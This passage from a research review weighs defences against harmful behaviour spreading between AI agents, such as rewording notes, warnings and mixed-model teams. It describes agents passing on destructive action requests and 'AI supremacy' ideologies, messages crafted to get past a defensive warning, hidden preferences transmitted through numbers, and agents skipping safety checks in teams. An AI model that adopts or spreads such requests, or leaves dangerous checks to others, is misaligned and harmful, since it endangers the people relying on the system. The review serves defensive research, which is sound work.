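These studies tested summaries and handoffs, which shorten or recast a message, so a plain paraphrase should lose less. Comparing a message with its paraphrase doesn't reveal every failure. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) notes that an agent may repeat an operation even though the handoff correctly records it as complete. A test of a paraphraser should therefore also check what the receiving agent does next.

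### Repeated rewriting

Damage accumulates if each agent rewrites the previous agent's version. Suppose each pass damages a share $m$ of the notes that are still intact. After $k$ passes, the damaged share is

$$1 - (1 - m)^k$$

With Priest's two estimates, 3.3% and 11.7%, ten passes would damage about 29% or 71% of notes.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of accumulation in a harder task. Models edited documents from 52 professional fields and then reversed each edit, so any remaining difference from the original was damage. The three best models lost 3% to 6% of the content after one edit and its reversal, and an average of 25% after ten such pairs. Most of the damage came from a few steps that each lost at least ten points. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Tests can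 also expose a change in how code behaves, but written notes have no equivalent.

Working from the original each time, rather than from the previous version, avoids most of the accumulated loss. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents used 300-character notes to pass on what they had learned. On the tasks with the largest losses, writing each note from the previous note instead of from the complete record accounted for 70% of the loss with GPT-6.1 Sol, 82% with GPT-6 Astra and 40% with the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. New agents that received the complete record did about as well as the agents that had produced it.

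### Lost correct agreement

A measure that weakens all agreement between a model and its copy also weakens agreement when the model is right to agree. Mahbub and Feng's synonym replacement had this effect on DeepSeek-V3. Steering the model's internal activity shows the problem more clearly.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three models from other families voted on which summary was better. When Llama picked its own summary, the researchers called the choice legitimate if the panel agreed and biased if it didn't.

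They then built steering vectors to add to Llama's internal activations. The simpler kind is a difference of averages:

$$v = \text{average activations for unbiased choices} - \text{average activations for biased choices}$$

For the other kind, the researchers used optimisation to search for a vector that made Llama pick GPT-3.5's summary in biased cases. They also tried fine-tuning. The table shows the share of Llama's choices that each method changed. The break-even column, calculated from the first two results columns, shows what share of Llama's choices of its own summary must be biased for the method to correct more of them than it spoils.

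| Method | Biased choices changed | Legitimate choices of its own summary changed | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary changed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% | 49% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 47% |
| Optimised vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 33% |
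| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 18% |

Even the best vector would do more harm than good unless at least a third of the judge's choices of its own work were wrong, which is unlikely in a capable team. Fine-tuning was the most selective method, but Barzdukas and colleagues seem to have trained and tested it on the same examples, so memorised answers may have helped. A prompt that reminded Llama of the bias changed none of the biased choices. The results table also lists changes of 88% and 100% in the other two groups for this prompt. A mild reminder is so unlikely to have that effect that those entries may be mislabelled.

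Even the 97% is hard to interpret. People who checked the panel's verdicts agreed with 84.7% of those used to class choices as legitimate, but only 43.8% of those used to class choices as biased. Many of the "biased" choices may therefore have been defensible, in which case the vectors replaced good judgements there too.

### The price of never trusting

Constant suspicion can also stop a team from acting. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) put three copies of a model in a survival game with a fourth, scripted partner. To escape, the group needed a four-part password, and each agent could solve only its own part. An agent could pay a coin to check another part or risk elimination by submitting the whole password. If no agent submitted a password in a round, the game eliminated one at random. Survivors scored the coins they hadn't spent.

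When the partner was always reliable, the four more capable models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checks slightly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. GPT-5.1 scored highest in all six scenarios (2.60 to 3.80), and Flash scored lowest (0.69 to 1.17). In the scenarios where the partner made mistakes, 99% of deaths among Flash's agents occurred because nobody submitted a password.

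Only one model, Flash, failed to form trust, and it may have had trouble committing to an answer for some other reason, so its results don't prove that distrust caused its losses. The rules of the game also penalize delay, and indecision caused most of the deaths for every model. Trust had risks too. Wrong passwords caused 32% of the deaths among GPT-5.1's agents, the largest share for any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 with a reliable partner, almost as much as GPT-5.1, but only 1.86 when the partner made two mistakes several games apart.

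An agent that checks every harmless note before it starts work could fail as Flash did. But listing a folder before deleting it takes seconds, and the agent can still delete the folder afterwards.

### Tokens and delay

The computing cost depends on how much text each measure makes a model read and write. As an example, suppose that:

- the note has 200 tokens, and the agent that reads it has a context of 10,000 tokens, including the note;
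- the agent normally writes 500 tokens in response;
- the instructions for a paraphraser, screener or reviewer take 150 tokens;
- writing a token costs five times as much as reading one;
- each model reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 100, and each call takes another half second to start.

The agent's ordinary step then costs as much as reading 12,500 tokens and takes 7.5 seconds. The measures add the following:

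| Addition | Tokens read | Tokens written | Extra cost | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sentence | 30 | 0 | 0.2% | under 0.01 s |
| Paraphrase | 350 | 200 | 11% | 2.6 s |
| Paraphrase and screening | 900 | 210 | 16% | 3.3 s |
| Second reviewer that sees only the note | 350 | 300 | 15% | 3.6 s |
| Second reviewer that sees the full context | 10,150 | 300 | 93% | 5.5 s |
| Listing the folder | 10,450 | 50 | 86% | 4.1 s |

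The last row includes one second to run the command and assumes that the agent then rereads its whole context. Many providers charge much less for text that a model has just processed, which would make this check far cheaper. The warning itself has almost no effect on performance, as Becker and colleagues' accuracy figures also suggested, but a warning that works will lead the agent to run some checks.

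Longer reasoning would change these estimates more than any other assumption. If the reviewer with the full context writes 2,000 tokens before its verdict instead of 300, its cost rises to 161% of the cost of the ordinary step and its delay to almost 23 seconds. The number of readers also matters, because a paraphraser needs to process a note only once, however many agents read it, while each reader has to run its own check.

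Measured costs can differ from such estimates. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files, the models read 2.0 to 4.6 times as many tokens, but the increase in total cost ranged from none to a factor of 2.2. GPT-5.4 finished in less than half the time because it wrote less.

### A weaker reviewer

Switching to a different reviewer usually means giving up the best available model. Research on combining answers shows how much capability that can sacrifice. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced a system in which several models answer a question and another model merges their answers. Using only open models, the system outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares answers with reference answers.

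In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether mixing different models improves the merged answer. They replaced answers from six different models with six answers from the strongest one and kept the same model to merge them. The score rose from 59.1 to 65.7. A second experiment used three small specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each task, six answers from the best model for that task beat all 13 mixtures the researchers tried.

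Mixing won narrowly when the system faced all three kinds of question without knowing which was which. The two best mixtures then beat repeated answers from the best all-round model by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. Li and colleagues also estimated how much quality and variety each mattered:

$$\text{performance} = \alpha \times \text{average quality} + \beta \times \text{variety} + \text{constant}$$

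Raising quality by one standard deviation helped 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as raising variety by one standard deviation. After 30 answers from one model, adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding one that was 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

These were small or older open models, and they were merging answers instead of reviewing them. A reviewer can contribute more easily, because it only needs to notice an error that the first model missed. The earlier formula for shared mistakes shows how much weaker a different model can be than a copy of the first model and still be as useful a reviewer. Suppose the first model and its copy each miss 20% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6 and a different model's misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first model's, the different model can miss up to 39% of errors and still leave no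 more uncaught than the copy would. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.3, which are closer to the estimates from Song's planted errors, the limit is only about 26%.

This comparison leaves out false alarms, such as the working programs that Codex broke in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. A developer should therefore measure both kinds of mistake before choosing a weaker reviewer because it was trained differently.

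### A decision rule

A measure is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the good work it blocks and the time it takes. For one note, the net benefit is

$$B = e\,c\,H - (1-e)\,f\,R - K$$

Here $e$ is the chance that the note is wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong notes the measure catches, and $H$ is the harm from acting on a wrong note. The measure also rejects a share $f$ of sound notes, with a loss of $R$ for each, and $K$ is the overhead. Rewording can also turn a sound note into a dangerous one. If it does this to a share $d$ of sound notes, it adds a loss of $(1-e)\,d\,H$.

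Suppose 2% of notes are wrong and rejecting a sound one wastes five minutes. Acting on a wrong note wastes ten minutes in a routine edit and destroys 100 hours of work in an irreversible deletion. The overhead is the delay from the previous table, assuming the extra tokens cost little compared with people's time. The other figures are also assumptions. For rewording, $d$ is 0.2%.

| Measure | Wrong notes caught | Sound notes rejected | Net benefit, routine edit | Net benefit, irreversible deletion |
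|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that leads to a check | 80% | 0.5% | +4 seconds | +96 minutes |
| Rewording with screening | 5% | 2% | −10 seconds | −6 minutes |
| Different reviewer with the full context | 40% | 5% | −15 seconds | +48 minutes |

Even the check is barely worth its overhead for the routine edit, and it stops being worthwhile if fewer than about 1.2% of notes are wrong. Almost any measure that catches a reasonable share of errors is worth its overhead for the deletion.

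Rewording fails in both settings because it creates more errors than it catches. Higher stakes don't help, since $H$ multiplies both. Rewording can pay only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,d$$

With these numbers, it must turn fewer than about one in a thousand sound notes into dangerous ones. Copying paths and stop labels exactly might achieve that, but nobody seems to have measured it for notes between agents.

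The reviewer's assumed catch rate of 40% is also probably too high for the deletion note, since a different model may make the same assumption about test folders. If the reviewer does catch 40% of the errors that remain after the folder check, adding it is worth another nine minutes per deletion.

The developer can also reduce the harm a mistake would do. If the developer can restore the files from a recent backup in ten minutes, a mistaken deletion does no more harm than a mistaken routine edit, and the second reviewer is no longer worth the delay.

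## Would these measures slow the spread of harmful behaviour between agents?

Rewording messages would probably slow the spread of harmful behaviour only slightly, because agents would still adopt it often enough to keep passing it on. In one study, a short warning to refuse requests to pass something on stopped nearly all spread, but an honest mistake like the deletion note contains no such request. Groups can also fail without anything spreading. Teams of copies built less safe software than single agents, largely because agents left safety checks to others, and changing their style would not correct that.

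### Why a small reduction may not be enough

Suppose each affected agent reaches $k$ readers, and each reader adopts the behaviour with probability $q$. On average, an affected agent then passes the behaviour on to

$$R = kq$$

others. If $R$ is above 1, each round produces more newly affected agents than the last. If it is below 1, the spread dies out on average. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a probability like $q$ for false claims: the chance that a falsehood in one agent's output becomes a premise for another agent.

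In the running example, an agent that believes the deletion note might delete its own test folder and then leave a similar note for others. Suppose six agents read each note. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Chance that a reader adopts the behaviour | $R$ | Newly affected agents in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 19 |
| 27% (a 10% relative cut) | 1.62 | 11 |
| 16% | 0.96 | 0.8 |
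| 5% | 0.3 | 0.002 |

A 10% cut is about what rewording might achieve. In Mahbub and Feng's synonym test, the four additional judges failed to pick the right answer 4% to 9% less often, in relative terms, after the rewording. If adoption fell by 10%, the number of newly affected agents would pass 1,000 in the fifteenth round instead of the twelfth, given enough agents. Stopping the spread requires a relative cut of at least

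$$1 - \frac{1}{kq}$$

which is 44% here. A 10% cut is enough only if $R$ is already below about 1.11.

Reducing the number of readers works as well as making them more critical. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates $k$ from how often an agent hands work on and how long it stays in the harmful state, and the same calculation applies to a note. If one agent an hour reads the note and it stays up for six hours, $k$ is 6. Removing it after three hours halves $R$ from 1.8 to 0.9 without making any reader more critical.

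Some agents may infect many more agents than others do, which an average can hide. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that pass between agents through the material they share. Among agents infected early enough to have time to spread the attack, 43% infected no others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the infections. Screening what the most widely read agents produce could therefore prevent more spread than slightly rewording every agent's notes.

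The simple model also leaves out whatever else a reader sees. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and measured how many later decisions changed. More decisions changed in chains and rings than in densely connected networks, although an answer in a dense network reaches more readers. Those readers also hear from agents that did not receive a biased answer, which may make them less likely to adopt the biased one. For such reasons, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* recommends estimating $R$ for each deployment instead of inferring it from a single-step test.

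### Ideas that agents pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas or goals that lead agents who adopt them to spread them further. In one of its two settings, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them had instructions to promote an ideology to the others by direct message. Another agent counted as affected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

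Some ideologies were fairly harmless, such as a passion for protecting whales, while others called for AI systems or one country to dominate. Harmful ideologies generally spread less. An "AI supremacy" ideology spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was also low when the ideology had to pass through a go-between to reach the rest of the team.

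In the other setting, a chain of meetings, two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each and then lost their context, so an idea could survive only in the files they kept. The affected agents then met new ones. In this setting, the researchers also tested messages that asked agents to carry out a specific action, sometimes a destructive one, and to pass the request on.

Agents that saved such a request in the file containing their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in an ordinary file. The spread can continue with two meetings per agent at the higher rate, but needs six at the lower one. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions might therefore slow the spread more than changing the style of their messages.

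More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the requests even when they were in its own instructions, and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI supremacy ideology, was about as susceptible to the requests as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with other work to do spread the requests less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. Telling agents they were on a social network also reduced spread substantially, which suggests information about a source can matter more for the spread of requests than it did in most of the judging experiments.

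The study offers some indirect evidence on rewording. To learn whether certain recurring themes helped the messages spread, the researchers had a model rewrite the messages without those themes. Overall, the requests for actions spread about as well as before, although one spread much less with Gemini 3 Flash and another spread more with Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the harmful ideologies spread less. But the rewriting removed some content along with the style, so the experiment did not test a faithful paraphraser.

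The agents also reworded ideas themselves. Over several meetings, an ideology often became milder but kept spreading about as well as before. But on a simulated social network, diluted retellings never spread an idea past the first new agent. Rewording can evidently weaken an idea if it loses enough of the content, but a paraphraser for work notes has to preserve it.

### What the warning recognises

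The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agent's standing instructions. It explained that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. It told the agent not to comply with such requests. With this paragraph in place, requests for actions completely stopped spreading in the main test.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 messages adapted to get past the warning. None spread beyond the first new agent. In a few cases, that agent carried out the action but refused to pass the message on, so the warning prevented spread more reliably than it prevented harm. The test used only requests for actions and only Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers say a more sophisticated attack might still succeed.

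The warning probably works so well because messages that don't clearly ask agents to pass them on tend to stop spreading, and messages that do ask match the warning. The deletion note makes a claim about a folder but contains no request, so an agent could follow the warning perfectly and still believe the note. For honest mistakes, a better comparison is Becker and colleagues' instruction to verify information, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

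The warning could also interfere with ordinary teamwork. "Run the tests before every commit, and tell the next agent to do the same" is a sensible request, but an agent given the warning might refuse it because it includes an instruction to pass it on. A developer should check that agents with the warning still accept such requests.

Repeating a model's instructions doesn't always help. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models play games in which each of three players could cooperate or exploit the others, and measured the models' stated traits before and after. After games with one malicious and one benevolent player, Llama-3.3-70B's agreeableness score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.32. When the researchers repeated the model's instructions before every turn, the score fell by 0.46. Adding statements that matched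 the model's original traits limited the fall to 0.06.

This is weak evidence against repeating a warning, because the instructions Chang and colleagues repeated began by telling the model it was a competitive game player. Repeating them may have made it more competitive. The effect also depended on the model, and GPT-OSS-120B's agreeableness hardly changed under any condition.

### A bias that the messages never mention

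*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference can pass between agents that never mention it. The agents picked it up just by reading one another's messages, without the extra training used in the subliminal learning experiments.

The researchers had found three-digit numbers that make a given model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite, though nobody fully understands why. They told the first of six Qwen2.5-7B agents in a chain to love one of these numbers and to get everyone to mention it. Each agent wrote to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

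Talking enthusiastically about any number changed the answers, so the fair comparison is with randomly chosen numbers. With the number that had the strongest effect for lions, the first agent named lions about 66 times as often as it did with random numbers, and the last agent about 6 times as often. Averaged over ten such numbers, the last agent's rate of naming lions was about twice its rate with random numbers. The effect was still statistically reliable at the last agent for only three of the ten animals tested.

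The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that had made the model more truthful with numbers that had made it less so. The average difference in accuracy on questions about common misconceptions was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Openly telling the model to be misaligned lowered its accuracy by about 15 points.

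Weckbecker and colleagues describe the effect as robust to paraphrasing, but they did not put a paraphraser between the agents. They base the claim on the agents' use of their own words and on some small early trials. The number itself could still pass from message to message. A paraphraser that sensibly copied numbers and file paths exactly would pass it on too, but one that dropped irrelevant details might remove it.

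Using a different model might work better, since the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model. A different model could read the number without developing the preference. But it might still repeat the number to a third agent running the original model, so one different model in the chain would not necessarily stop the preference from spreading. The researchers did not test this.

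### Would a mixed team help?

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared models but reported no tests of teams that mixed them. They expect an ideology to be harder to keep intact in a more varied population, which is plausible but untested.

In the spread model, suppose half of such a team's six readers run a model that never adopts the behaviour, while the others still adopt it 30% of the time. The average $q$ is then 15%, and $R$ falls from 1.8 to 0.9. That is a much larger reduction than rewording seems likely to achieve, but it comes from the second model's resistance. A different model that was just as susceptible would leave $R$ at 1.8, unless the behaviour passed less easily between the two models.

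*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that mixing models did not remove failures that models from different families share. Mixed teams still amplified certain security flaws in code, spread bias in hiring decisions and widened differences between academic fields in peer review. The failures also persisted over ten runs with random sampling, which is evidence against style randomisation too, at least when the variety comes only from sampling.

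### When each agent leaves the check to others

A harmful outcome can arise without spreading from one agent to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could meet both goals on the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

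The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

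Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered fewer of its dangerous mistakes. When they did discover one, they were less likely to try to fix it. The researchers compared several arrangements with the ordinary team and calculated how much of each improvement these three behaviours (testing, discovering and fixing) could explain:

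| Arrangement | Increase in sepsis cases caught (points) | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The document set out safety requirements for everyone and seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to focus on safety.

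The 84% does not prove the cause. Another model identified the three behaviours from transcripts, and it already knew how each run had turned out. That could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the behaviours consistently explained part of the difference.

Even so, familiar style and shared belief don't explain the difference well. The single agent had the same weights as the team members, so it had the same writing habits and background assumptions. It also worked from a context full of its own text. The team differed in who had the job of checking the whole program.

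The agent reading the deletion note may have the same problem. It might skip the check, however the note is worded, because inspecting the folder seems to be the writer's job. A rule that whoever runs a deletion command must first list the folder's contents would assign the job clearly.

### From judging two answers to working in a team

Most of the evidence on rewording comes from judges that compare two answers, give a verdict and stop. The reader of the deletion note sees a single message, has tools to check it and has more work to do afterwards. A result such as seven more correct verdicts per hundred therefore doesn't translate directly into a change in $q$.

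Tools make the reader's willingness to check more important than its initial belief. Suppose a reader believes the note with probability $a$ and, regardless of that belief, checks the folder with probability $c$. If a check always reveals the mistake, then

$$q = a(1-c)$$

If a reader has a 70% chance of believing a note and a 50% chance of checking it, $q$ is 35%. Rewording that lowers the chance of belief to 65% reduces $q$ only to 32.5%, while an instruction that raises the chance of checking to 90% reduces it to 7%. With six readers per note, $R$ would be 2.1 originally, 1.95 after the rewording and 0.42 after the instruction.

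Repeated rounds between agents can slow or help the spread of a mistake in a shared note. Each new reader has another chance to notice the mistake, but copies of the same model may all skip the check for the same reason. An agent that has acted on the note also has that action in its context, and models tend to defend what they have already done. Experiments that use models as judges usually start each verdict in a new prompt, so they don't measure this effect. No published study seems to have put a paraphraser between the agents of a working team and counted how many adopted a harmful behaviour.

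### Why a reworded false claim is still false

"Deleting it is safe" and "Removing it is fine" mean the same thing, so if the first is false, a faithful paraphraser will repeat the mistake. To correct it, the paraphraser would need to know what is in the folder, and if it could find that out, it could report the junctions directly.

The rewording also has to be repeated for each new note, because an agent that accepts the claim will restate it in its own words, which will be familiar to the other copies.

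Rewording may even make a false claim look better supported. If three agents repeat the same false note about a folder's contents word for word in a shared log, a later reader can see that the entries probably have a common origin. If a paraphraser rewords each entry, they may look like three independent findings. A link from each entry to the original note, and to any command output behind it, would let the reader see that no agent had listed the folder.
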